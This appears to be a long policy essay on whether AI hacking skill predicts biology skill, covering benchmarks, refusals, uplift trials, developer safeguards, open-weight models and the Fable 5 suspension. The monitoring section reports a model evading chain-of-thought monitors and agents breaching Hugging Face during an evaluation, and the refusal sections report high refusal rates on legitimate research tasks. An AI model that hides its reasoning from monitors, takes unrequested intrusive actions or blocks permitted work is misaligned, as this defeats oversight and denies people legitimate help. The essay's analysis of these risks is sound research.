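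The method gives each model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a steepness s, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

A model whose capability (C) equals the test's difficulty (D) should score 50%. A model for which s(C − D) is 2 should score about 88%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and s that best reproduce all the known scores. This allows an old model to be compared with a new one even if they took different tests, as long as other models took both tests.

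The method assumes that a single ability determines all the scores. A model that got much better at programming laboratory robots but no better at troubleshooting would still score higher on the index. Since programming also helps with hacking, part of any correlation between the index and hacking scores could be due to programming skill alone.

Refusals also make the index harder to interpret. Developers train models to refuse dangerous biology questions and add filters to block those questions. If a model refuses 35% of a test and correctly answers 60% of the rest, it scores 60% when testers leave out the refusals and 39% when they count them as wrong. On a SecureBio test about especially dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Both did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered, but those questions may have been easier.

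Refusal rates also vary widely between models. Wintermute et al. (2026) gave legitimate research tasks to 16 combinations of model and agent software, and each refused between 7% and 74% of them. Filters that acted before the model began reasoning caused most of the refusals. A low biology score may therefore reflect a company's caution rather than a model's lack of skill. GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then gave a partly correct answer, so a refusal doesn't always mean that the model gave no help.

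SecureBio acknowledges that some newer models score below older ones because refusals count against them. It says the best models are still improving despite this, so the upward trend is probably real. But uneven refusals can make hacking and biology skills look less closely related than they are, so any estimate of the correlation needs scores from models with safeguards turned off.

### One ability or many?

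If a single general ability determined how well a model does every task, skill at hacking would predict skill at biology quite well. Psychologists have debated a similar idea about people since Charles Spearman proposed a general factor of intelligence, *g*, in 1904. In that literature, "general intelligence" means that abilities correlate, not just that someone has many of them (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*).

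AI models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. In a set of tests from its benchmarking hub, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.) The median was 0.68 for tests of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, almost as high as the 0.79 for tests of the same kind. One passage of Epoch AI's write-up swaps these two figures.

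Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum captured about half the variation, and the tests that dominated it all had positive weights, so a model that scored high on one tended to score high on the others. This strongly supports some kind of general factor, but leaves the other half of the variation unexplained. None of the twelve tests with the largest weights is about hacking or laboratory work, and the closest to biology is a set of graduate-level science questions.

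The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at using computers to complete tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest were all Anthropic's Claude models. Epoch AI's analysis names this component "Claudiness" and suggests that it reflects what Anthropic chose to work on. Hacking mostly involves using computers to complete tasks, so a developer with Anthropic's priorities might improve its models' hacking skills faster than their biology skills.

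Earlier studies found different numbers of factors. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, while Ilić found only one.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor, and either would produce much the same scores. In what it calls a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who raises it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, which rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one.

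In a contingent world, a developer could make a model much better at programming without making it better at biology, by leaving biology out of the training. That wouldn't work in a deep world. SecureBio's forecast could come true in either world, because developers have commercial reasons to improve their models' biology skills. Anthropic, for instance, markets Mythos 5.2 to life scientists as well as security teams.

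### Five invented models

Scores on two tests will correlate if both rise with each generation of models, whatever the reason for the rise. Epoch AI warns that this affects its own figures, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Suppose a developer releases five models in a row, with these invented scores:

| Model | Hacking score | Gain | Biology score | Gain |
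|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | – | 10 | – |
| Second | 25 | +15 | 15 | +5 |
| Third | 30 | +5 | 30 | +15 |
| Fourth | 45 | +15 | 35 | +5 |
| Fifth | 50 | +5 | 50 | +15 |

The correlation of about 0.94 between the two columns of scores is weaker evidence that the skills go together than it appears, because the correlation between the gains is −1. Whenever hacking improved a lot, biology improved only a little, and vice versa. The developer in this example might have alternated between working on hacking and working on biology.

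Anyone who used the 0.94 to make a forecast would be right about the long run but wrong about every step. After the second model's leap in hacking, they would have expected an equal leap in biology, but the gain was only 5 points. Someone who saw Mythos Preview's leap in April 2026 and asked whether the next model would make a similar one in biology was in nearly the same position.

Gains are better evidence than levels, but they are harder to measure. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, reports that the leaderboard's overall scores contain substantial measurement noise. A gain is the difference between two scores, so it contains noise from both. If each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the gain has a standard error of about 2.8 points, more than half the size of the smaller gains in the table.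 Five models also provide only four gains, far too few for a firm conclusion.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by comparing many models released within a few months of one another, with safeguards off and identical settings. If the models that were unusually good at hacking for their release date were also unusually good at biology, age couldn't explain the link. The tests would also have to be hard enough to distinguish between models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found that many biology questions no longer do this, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. An average over all the questions could hide those gains.

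An experiment would provide even better evidence. A developer could train a copy of a model further on hacking alone, then test both the original and the copy on biology. If the copy did better, that would be direct evidence that progress in hacking carries over to biology. Developers have the models and tests to do this, but no such result appears to be public.

### Where the two have come apart

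Mythos Preview is the most important real case. Its hacking improved enormously on some tests, such as writing Firefox exploits, and less on others. It scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a test of exploiting real vulnerabilities, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

Mythos Preview had mixed results in biology, according to its system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the model. It was better than earlier models at helping biologists plan work on a difficult but already published virus. In a test of designing biological sequences, it was the first model to nearly match leading experts, though it improved only moderately on Opus 4.6. It did worse than both Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 at designing DNA orders that get past screening. Gary Marcus went too far in complaining that Mythos was no better at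 biology than the last model, but none of its gains in biology came close to its leap in exploits.

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to try to plan a biological or chemical catastrophe with the model's help. They rated its usefulness from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. The experts found it good at summarising research and producing ideas, but overconfident and poor at telling promising ideas from implausible ones.

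Anthropic uses two thresholds for the risk from chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help more capable groups, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, with new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did. Anthropic found it hard to be confident about whether Mythos Preview reached CB-1, but applied the safeguards for that threshold. It judged that the model did not reach CB-2.

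Mythos 5 scored only modestly above Mythos Preview on tests of exploit development. Anthropic placed it below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic was therefore less sure about biological risk after this small gain in hacking skill than after the earlier large one, when the decision was fairly clear, somewhat as in the invented table. It also placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, again with some uncertainty.

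Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, improved in both fields. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports two hacking tests and one of designing new proteins:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5, safeguards off | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| Rediscovering published flaws | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Designing proteins | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

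All three tests rank the models in the same order, as we would expect if the capabilities were correlated, but the size of the gains differs. From Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2, the hacking scores rose by more than 8 points and the protein score by 2.5. These are a company's results for its own models, and points on different tests aren't equivalent. Still, outside opinion also suggests that hacking improved more than biology. In Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), an engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, says Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results at finding flaws. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls the biology results "a modest improvement all around" and agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of CB-2.

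However, thresholds are a crude way to compare the fields. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5.2 is below its second threshold for hacking, which requires a model to run whole operations alone and develop new attacks. Anthropic therefore reached the same verdict in both fields, despite the different gains. Thezvi complains that Anthropic hasn't said what biology result would change its mind.

OpenAI also rates hacking and biology separately, and the two ratings have not risen together. In July 2025 the company began treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, when none of its models had reached High in hacking. By September 2026 the hacking rating was higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a list of key safety facts that includes a Critical rating for cybersecurity but not for biology. OpenAI would probably have included a Critical rating for biology if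 Astra had reached it.

This doesn't show that Astra is weak at biology. OpenAI says a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in two ways, one of which is producing working zero-day exploits for many hardened systems without human help. Testers can check that directly. They cannot safely test whether a model could cause an epidemic, so a biological rating involves more guesswork and depends more on how cautious the company is.

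### Novices in a laboratory

The last two premises of the correlated capability argument are that the model gives a person real uplift and that the person can do the rest of the work. Even a perfect correlation between hacking and biology test scores would leave both untested. A commenter on SecureBio's essay raised this objection, asking how anyone would prove that a higher index score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory.

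The best evidence so far comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Everyone attempted harmless tasks that together resembled the work needed to construct a virus.

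The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) did, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%). There is no sign here that AI helped, but with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group. Even that gap fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI somewhat lowering people's chances of success, having no effect, or more than doubling them. The estimate also calls for caution because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing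 the data.

The participants used models from mid-2025, well before Mythos Preview. In an even smaller trial, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) gave ten novices a genetic engineering task and also found no significant benefit. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, so the reassuring result may be out of date.

Novices gain far more when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it, and beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. The models scored higher alone than the novices did using them, but in a laboratory a model needs someone to do the physical work.

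### Cheap retries and slow ones

When hacking, a model can learn from its mistakes within seconds, and another attempt usually costs little. A failed biology experiment takes longer and gives less information about what went wrong. Cells may take days to grow, and if they die, the cause could be a contaminated bottle, a bad batch of an ingredient, the wrong temperature or careless handling. The model learns only what the person doing the experiment notices and reports. Each new attempt also uses up materials, and buying more may attract attention.

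If each attempt at a hypothetical task has a 10% chance of success, thirty independent attempts give a 96% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^30). Done one after another, those attempts would take five hours on a computer at ten minutes each, but about seven months in a laboratory at a week each.

The same difference affects training. A developer can have a model attempt a hacking exercise thousands of times and reward the attempts that work, because software can check the result. Advice about a laboratory procedure can't be checked as quickly and easily. This is a reason to expect hacking to improve faster than practical biology, even if both draw on the same general ability. Protein design on a computer falls in between, since programs can predict whether a design will work but only an experiment can confirm it. Automated laboratories, like the one GPT-5 directed, also reduce the difference,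 at least for routine experiments.

People who worry about biology reply that a model doesn't have to do the physical work to be dangerous. An experienced biologist can already handle cells and equipment, and may only need help troubleshooting an experiment or solving a problem outside their specialty. Models are good at both. SecureBio's experts concluded that GPT-5.5's refusals probably limit how much it helps a novice, but that it might help an experienced attacker identify obstacles and choose a research direction.

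Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5.2 support a cautious version of this reply. Teams had 16 hours to work on a scenario involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thezvi quotes Anthropic's findings that 13 of the 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished in time without the model, and that graders estimated it had saved 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Both findings are people's estimates, made without a comparison group. No team's plan has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made subtle errors of judgement, such as citing barely relevant research.

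Saving an expert three weeks of reading and calculation is uplift, but it matters little if the expert spends most of a two-year project waiting for cultures and repeating failed experiments. Good advice on the failed experiments could save much more time. The laboratory trials so far have tested novices, who often lack the skill to use such advice, and none has measured how much a model helps an experienced biologist at the bench.

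## Safeguards on the models: access, refusals and monitoring

An AI model's skill at hacking or biology is dangerous only if an attacker can use it. Developers try to prevent that by choosing their customers, training models to refuse dangerous requests, and monitoring what customers do. These safeguards counter direct transfer and access through break-in by denying attackers the hacking skill, and they counter correlated capability by reducing uplift. Most of them don't make banks or power stations any less vulnerable. An attacker who can't use the best model will use the next best, so a safeguard reduces what the attacker can do only by the difference in ability between the two models.

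### A head start for defenders

Project Glasswing is different because it aims to make the software itself harder to exploit. Through this programme, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic added more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. If these organisations repair flaws in their software before attackers have a comparable model, attackers will find less to exploit. This works well against direct transfer, because repairing a common operating system protects both a bank and a water company that use it.

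By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations from over 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

Staged release fails if the flaws go unfixed, and it helps outsiders only indirectly. It would also do less against biological risk, because vaccines and protective equipment take far longer to develop and distribute than software patches.

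### Verified users

In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into its larger *Cyber Verification Program*, which security professionals can apply to join. The program has three tiers. The lowest, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malware and is open to individuals who prove their identity with a government photo ID. Red Team Access lets organisations develop exploits and attack systems with the owners' permission. Specialized Access covers tests of the most critical systems, such as power grids and systems for transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each application for this tier with the US government and normally allows no more than 25 users per organisation.

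OpenAI's equivalent is called Daybreak. When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-6 Astra in September, it limited the model's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through a level called Daybreak Blue.

Verification keeps most potential attackers away from the models' hacking ability, but it fails if someone steals a verified account or an approved tester turns dishonest. Anthropic requires members to replace their keys, which connect their programs to the model, at least every seven days, and the two higher tiers also require background checks on staff. However, organisations attest to many of these precautions themselves. Red teams must also confirm that someone with authority over a system has approved each test, but Anthropic cannot easily check this for every target.

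### Refusals and classifiers

OpenAI tested how well it had trained its models to refuse dangerous requests by using its own set of cyber jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get help that a model's safeguards should prevent. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so the share not refused fell by almost four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

OpenAI chose the requests and ran the test, so outsiders can't tell how closely the requests resemble what real attackers send. They also don't know whether the 8.5% led to serious help or trivial answers. The test was built from known jailbreaks, so it can't measure resistance to undiscovered ones. It also doesn't show how often Astra refuses legitimate defenders.

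The 91.5% is also a share of requests, not of attackers who would fail. An attacker who made ten attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one request will often refuse similar ones, and a series of refusals may alert the company. The figure also appears to measure the model alone, so OpenAI's full set of safeguards may stop more.

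*Classifiers* are separate programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. They can catch a request that the model fails to refuse. Some also examine the model's internal activity as it works. Anthropic relies on classifiers to block exploit writing and most biology research on its Fable models, the public counterparts of Mythos. A less capable model answers the blocked requests instead.

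According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but it is judging its own change, which its customers wanted. Anthropic could be right, because a more accurate classifier raises fewer false alarms, but the drop in blocks doesn't prove it.

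No developer claims that its safeguards are perfect. In February 2026, AISI announced that it had an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but that someone will probably find one eventually. Anthropic aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to develop, and to catch the people who use them.

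### Monitoring accounts and guarding weights

To catch misuse, Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, a policy that it says has hurt it with customers. OpenAI refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk and looks for signs of misuse across their separate conversations. If a company closes an attacker's account, it reduces the number of attempts the attacker can make and may be able to warn victims in time for them to limit the damage.

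Monitoring often works only after an attack has begun. For example, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in September 2025, which it disclosed that November, but some of the intrusions succeeded. A company also sees only what happens on its own models. The attacker who broke into the Monterrey water utility used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither company had a full record.

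OpenAI also monitors Astra for harmful actions that no user asked for, as in the breach of Hugging Face, and can stop a task automatically. These monitors rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. This makes the monitors a less reliable backup, but they may also have fewer violations to catch, because OpenAI found that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

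All these safeguards fail if someone steals the model's weights, so developers also have to guard against theft. For Astra, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and encrypted the copies of the model that it saves during training. Such measures can fail if an employee helps the thief, and the developer cannot recall a stolen copy. A rival can also reproduce some of a model's abilities without stealing the weights, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic treats unauthorised distillation as a separate threat.

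### Subject, user or pattern of actions

Filters that look for words like "bank" or "turbine" miss much of direct transfer. The freight company, a bank and a water company may all use the same popular database program, and a flaw in it would be the same for each. Someone could ask a model to find that flaw without mentioning a target, or even having chosen one, and the filter would miss the request. The same filter might block a bank employee who was checking the bank's own software.

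Fable's classifiers avoid this problem by blocking exploit work regardless of the target. This covers far more of direct transfer, but it also stops many defenders, who need the same techniques to test their own systems. Filtering by domain becomes more useful late in an attack on machinery, when the attacker has to ask about pumps or valves, but the plant's own engineers ask similar questions every day.

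Biology requests are often easier to recognise, because they name organisms, genes and laboratory procedures. But the subject is so broad that a filter can block a huge amount of harmless work, as Fable's does. A more selective filter has to judge how dangerous each request is. SecureBio's BioTIER test checks whether models refuse hazardous biology requests, even heavily disguised ones, and still help with harmless research. SecureBio also warns that biological danger will probably increase gradually, so there may be no clear point at which to start refusing. Some biological work looks like ordinary programming, which makes it harder to detect by subject.

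A bank's security team and a criminal can send the same request for different reasons, and verifying users' identities solves part of this problem. SecureBio wants a national standard that would keep advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default. But identity checks reveal little about what a verified user will do.

A third approach is to monitor the pattern of actions. A request to scan a computer may be innocent, but an agent that scans hundreds of companies, tries stolen passwords and copies customer records probably isn't. A monitor can detect this pattern without identifying the victims as banks or water companies, but it needs a long enough record, and by then the attack may be well advanced. Authorised testers also imitate intruders, so their work can look much the same.

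False alarms are a serious problem at this scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has ten million accounts and 100 of them belong to attackers. A monitor that correctly flags 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 99 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged account in a thousand is dangerous. If reviewers could then clear 99% of the innocent accounts by checking who the users are, about 1,000 would remain alongside the 99 attackers, or about one attacker in every eleven accounts. A combination of filters can therefore work much better than any one of them. Biology has another advantage here, because the subject alone excludes most customers.

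### How long open models leave

The developer of an open-weight model such as Beam can't withdraw the model, close a user's account or monitor the copies that people download. Users can also often reverse its refusal training easily. Once an open model is as good at hacking as today's best closed models, the safeguards on those closed models will no longer keep that level of skill from attackers.

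AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it used fewer tests. AISI also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup for them.

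If the same gap holds for Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, attackers would have an equally capable open model between August and November. But AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will make the same leap as Mythos Preview. The estimate also covers only hacking, so it can't be used to judge how long safeguards on biology will remain effective.

The first big test came in July with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed the model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the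 best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step attack on an undefended network, in one of ten attempts. It averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Opus 4.6, from February, had averaged 16, so by this measure Kimi K3 was about five months behind. Judged by whether a model had completed the attack at least once, it was only about three months behind Mythos Preview. The three-month figure is much less reliable, because one success in ten is consistent with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%.

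The assessment was preliminary. The testers turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers get less help from those models than the testers did. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the tests. Moonshot later released the weights, TechInformed reported, so it can no longer add safeguards to the copies that people have downloaded.

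The value of the delay depends on how quickly defenders install repairs. Suppose attackers get a comparable model four months after defenders do, and a software maker fixes a flaw on the first day. A water company that installs the repair within three months is safe from attackers who find that flaw with the new model, but one that takes a year is exposed for eight months. If nobody finds and repairs the flaw, the delay only postpones the attack. According to CyberScoop, a joint report by three security organisations concluded that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

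AISI mentions some safeguards that might survive the release of a model's weights, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In tests on open protein models, AISI found that this worked, but that the protection might not last if someone trained the model further.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 2 June 2026 Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to everyone. A week later it released Fable 5, with classifiers it considered strong enough. On 12 June it received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic employees in the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department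 had sent the letter.

The department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't separate its foreign users from its American ones that quickly, so it turned off both models for everyone. Businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks.

The government was apparently worried about a jailbreak. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, and that officials had described only a narrow method that found a few minor, publicly known flaws. It said other models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the method exposed more serious abilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

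On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a group of trusted American organisations, which MeriTalk reported operate and defend critical infrastructure. Four days later the department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with new classifiers, which also blocked some routine programming. The department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

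The episode shows that the US government can get a model withdrawn within hours, which would be valuable if a dangerous jailbreak were spreading. But a rule based on nationality targeted the danger poorly. Had Anthropic been able to apply it exactly, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a hospital's security team in an allied country lost access. If Anthropic is right that other models could do the same things, the suspension also did little to limit what attackers could do.

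It isn't clear whether the new safeguards were necessary. According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic said that CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI said this about the old safeguards, the case for withdrawing the model looks weak. But the quotation comes from Anthropic, and safeguards that are strong overall can still have one serious gap.

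### Existing powers and mandatory testing

The Commerce Department acted under export control law, which is meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. Legal commentators cited by Woodward and Rogoyski say the department had never before enforced such controls against access to a running AI model. The law offers no obvious way to stop an American company from selling a dangerous model to Americans.

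The government's other powers are mostly informal. An executive order signed in June set up a process for reviewing leading models before release. Amodei argued that the government should go further and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). California and New York require large developers by law to publish safety plans and test results, but publication alone doesn't stop a release.

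The framework that Anthropic published with Amodei's June essay would let the government block a dangerous release and impose fines based on a company's worldwide revenue. Developers would have to test their models for biological, cyber and other catastrophic risks, and pay at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of the results. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, by developers that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research.

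SecureBio proposes a gentler approach in which federal agencies would buy and use only models that had undergone independent biological testing. Developers that submitted to tests and fixed any problems found would get some protection from lawsuits. Virginia is studying a voluntary system in which expert bodies would certify models that pass testing.

A legal standard would have improved the handling of Fable 5. Officials could have tested the reported jailbreak against published criteria, and Anthropic could have disputed the result before it lost its customers. Testing and dispute would take longer than 90 minutes, so the law would probably also need a short emergency power followed by a prompt review.

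Mandatory tests would still leave gaps. Evaluators can test a closed model with the safeguards its customers will face, but they need to test an open model without safeguards, because users can remove them. A US law may have little effect on a company in Beijing that publishes its model's weights. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that regulators concentrate on public releases. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a test required only before release might have come too late.

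### The case against restriction

Restrictions exclude many defenders. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview. By then Anthropic had given access to roughly 200 organisations, at most about one in a thousand of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers it thought would probably need the most advanced tools. That share understates the programme's reach, because a software maker's repairs protect all its customers, but those repairs do little for a small utility that has configured its own systems carelessly.

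The newer verification scheme admits many more people, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier within two days. Red Team applications were taking longer than their two-week target because of high demand. OpenAI also expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with legitimate work more than it wanted. Attackers who use open models don't have to wait for approval, so these delays can put defenders at a disadvantage.

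Restricting access also gives a few companies a great deal of power. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A security firm that loses access to the best model may lose customers to a competitor that still has it. Governments that host AI developers gain similar power over other countries. After the suspension, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

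Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries GPS in a crisis, and that possibility was enough to make its European allies pay for their own system. Countries that distrust American AI companies may similarly turn to open models, which no developer monitors. If so, a restriction meant to prevent misuse would push some users towards models with fewer safeguards.

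Critics also suspect commercial motives. Axios expected people to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to protect its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Woodward and Rogoyski complain more generally that developers who need huge investments benefit from announcing how dangerous their models are. The size thresholds in Anthropic's framework would exempt small competitors, but the largest companies could still most easily afford the testing.

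Independent tests have confirmed much of the hacking ability, so the danger is more than marketing. Commercial interest can also make safeguards too weak. Customers complained that Fable's filters were too broad, and a company that keeps blocking legitimate work may lose customers to a more permissive rival.

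## Safeguards at the targets: separation, repair and recovery

Banks, utilities, armed forces and laboratories can make their own systems harder to enter and easier to restore, even though they can't control which AI model an attacker uses. Most ways to do this predate AI hacking. Claudia Buch, the chief banking supervisor at the European Central Bank (ECB), told a hearing that attacks on banks had become noticeably faster and more intense over the past year, but that the work needed to improve cybersecurity had not really changed (Canepa and Lauer, 2026, *EZB-Aufseherin Buch warnt vor späteren Folgen des Iran-Kriegs für Banken*).

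| Measure | Step it breaks | Does it hold against a better model? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster repair | Exploiting a flaw | Partly, because a better model may find other flaws | Testing and downtime |
| Fewer exposed systems | Getting in | Mostly | Forgotten connections |
| Separate networks | Moving to more valuable computers | Mostly, unless the barrier has a flaw | Shortcuts that staff create |
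| One-way data links | Sending commands to machinery | Yes, on that link | Updates need another route |
| Human authorisation | Turning control into harm | Yes, if the person has independent information | Deception and haste |
| Independent safety systems | Causing physical damage | Yes, if an intruder cannot reprogram them | Some share a network with the plant |
| Manual operation | Keeping a service down | Yes | Too few trained staff |
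| Recovery from clean systems | Keeping a service down | Mostly | Cost and untested backups |

Safeguards that don't depend on software the attacker can reach work no matter which AI model the attacker uses. For example, an exploit can't hold a spring-loaded relief valve shut or stop an engineer from closing a breaker by hand. Repairing software flaws is the safeguard that depends most on the attacker's model, because next year's models may find flaws that today's models miss.

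The later measures also limit the harm when the earlier ones fail. In the invented freight company example, an attacker who was perfect at entering and crossing networks still had only a one in 40 chance of stopping deliveries for a week. If the company practised recovery until this attacker's chance of defeating it fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the overall chance would fall to one in 200.

### Repair as a queue

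New flaws join a queue, and a limited number of people test and install the patches. If the number of flaws arriving each week, a, is larger than the number the team repairs, r, the backlog grows by a − r every week.

Suppose a bank's team can install 20 patches a week and needs to install only 15, so it has no backlog. Then AI lets researchers and software makers find flaws twice as fast, and 30 patches arrive each week. The backlog grows by 10 a week and reaches 520 after a year. If the team installs patches in the order they arrive, a new patch then waits 26 weeks.

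Giving the bank the same AI model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose each repair takes ten hours of staff time, two to understand the flaw and eight to test and install the patch. If the model eliminates the first two hours, the team can make 25 repairs a week instead of 20. The backlog still grows by five a week and reaches 260 after a year. To stop it growing, the bank would have to speed up testing, hire more people, or remove software it doesn't need.

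In practice, banks repair the most dangerous flaws first. If only five of the 30 weekly flaws are critical, a bank can repair those five without delay. The ESRB warns that this system could break down if too many flaws are severe. Staff have to assess each flaw separately for each system it affects, so deciding the order takes time. An attacker may also be able to chain together the lesser flaws that the bank has put off.

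The backlog need not grow forever. An old program contains a limited number of flaws, and developers will release fewer new ones if they first check their code with AI models. This is a good reason to expect defenders to benefit in the long run, but nobody knows how long the backlog will take to clear.

### Software that is slow to patch

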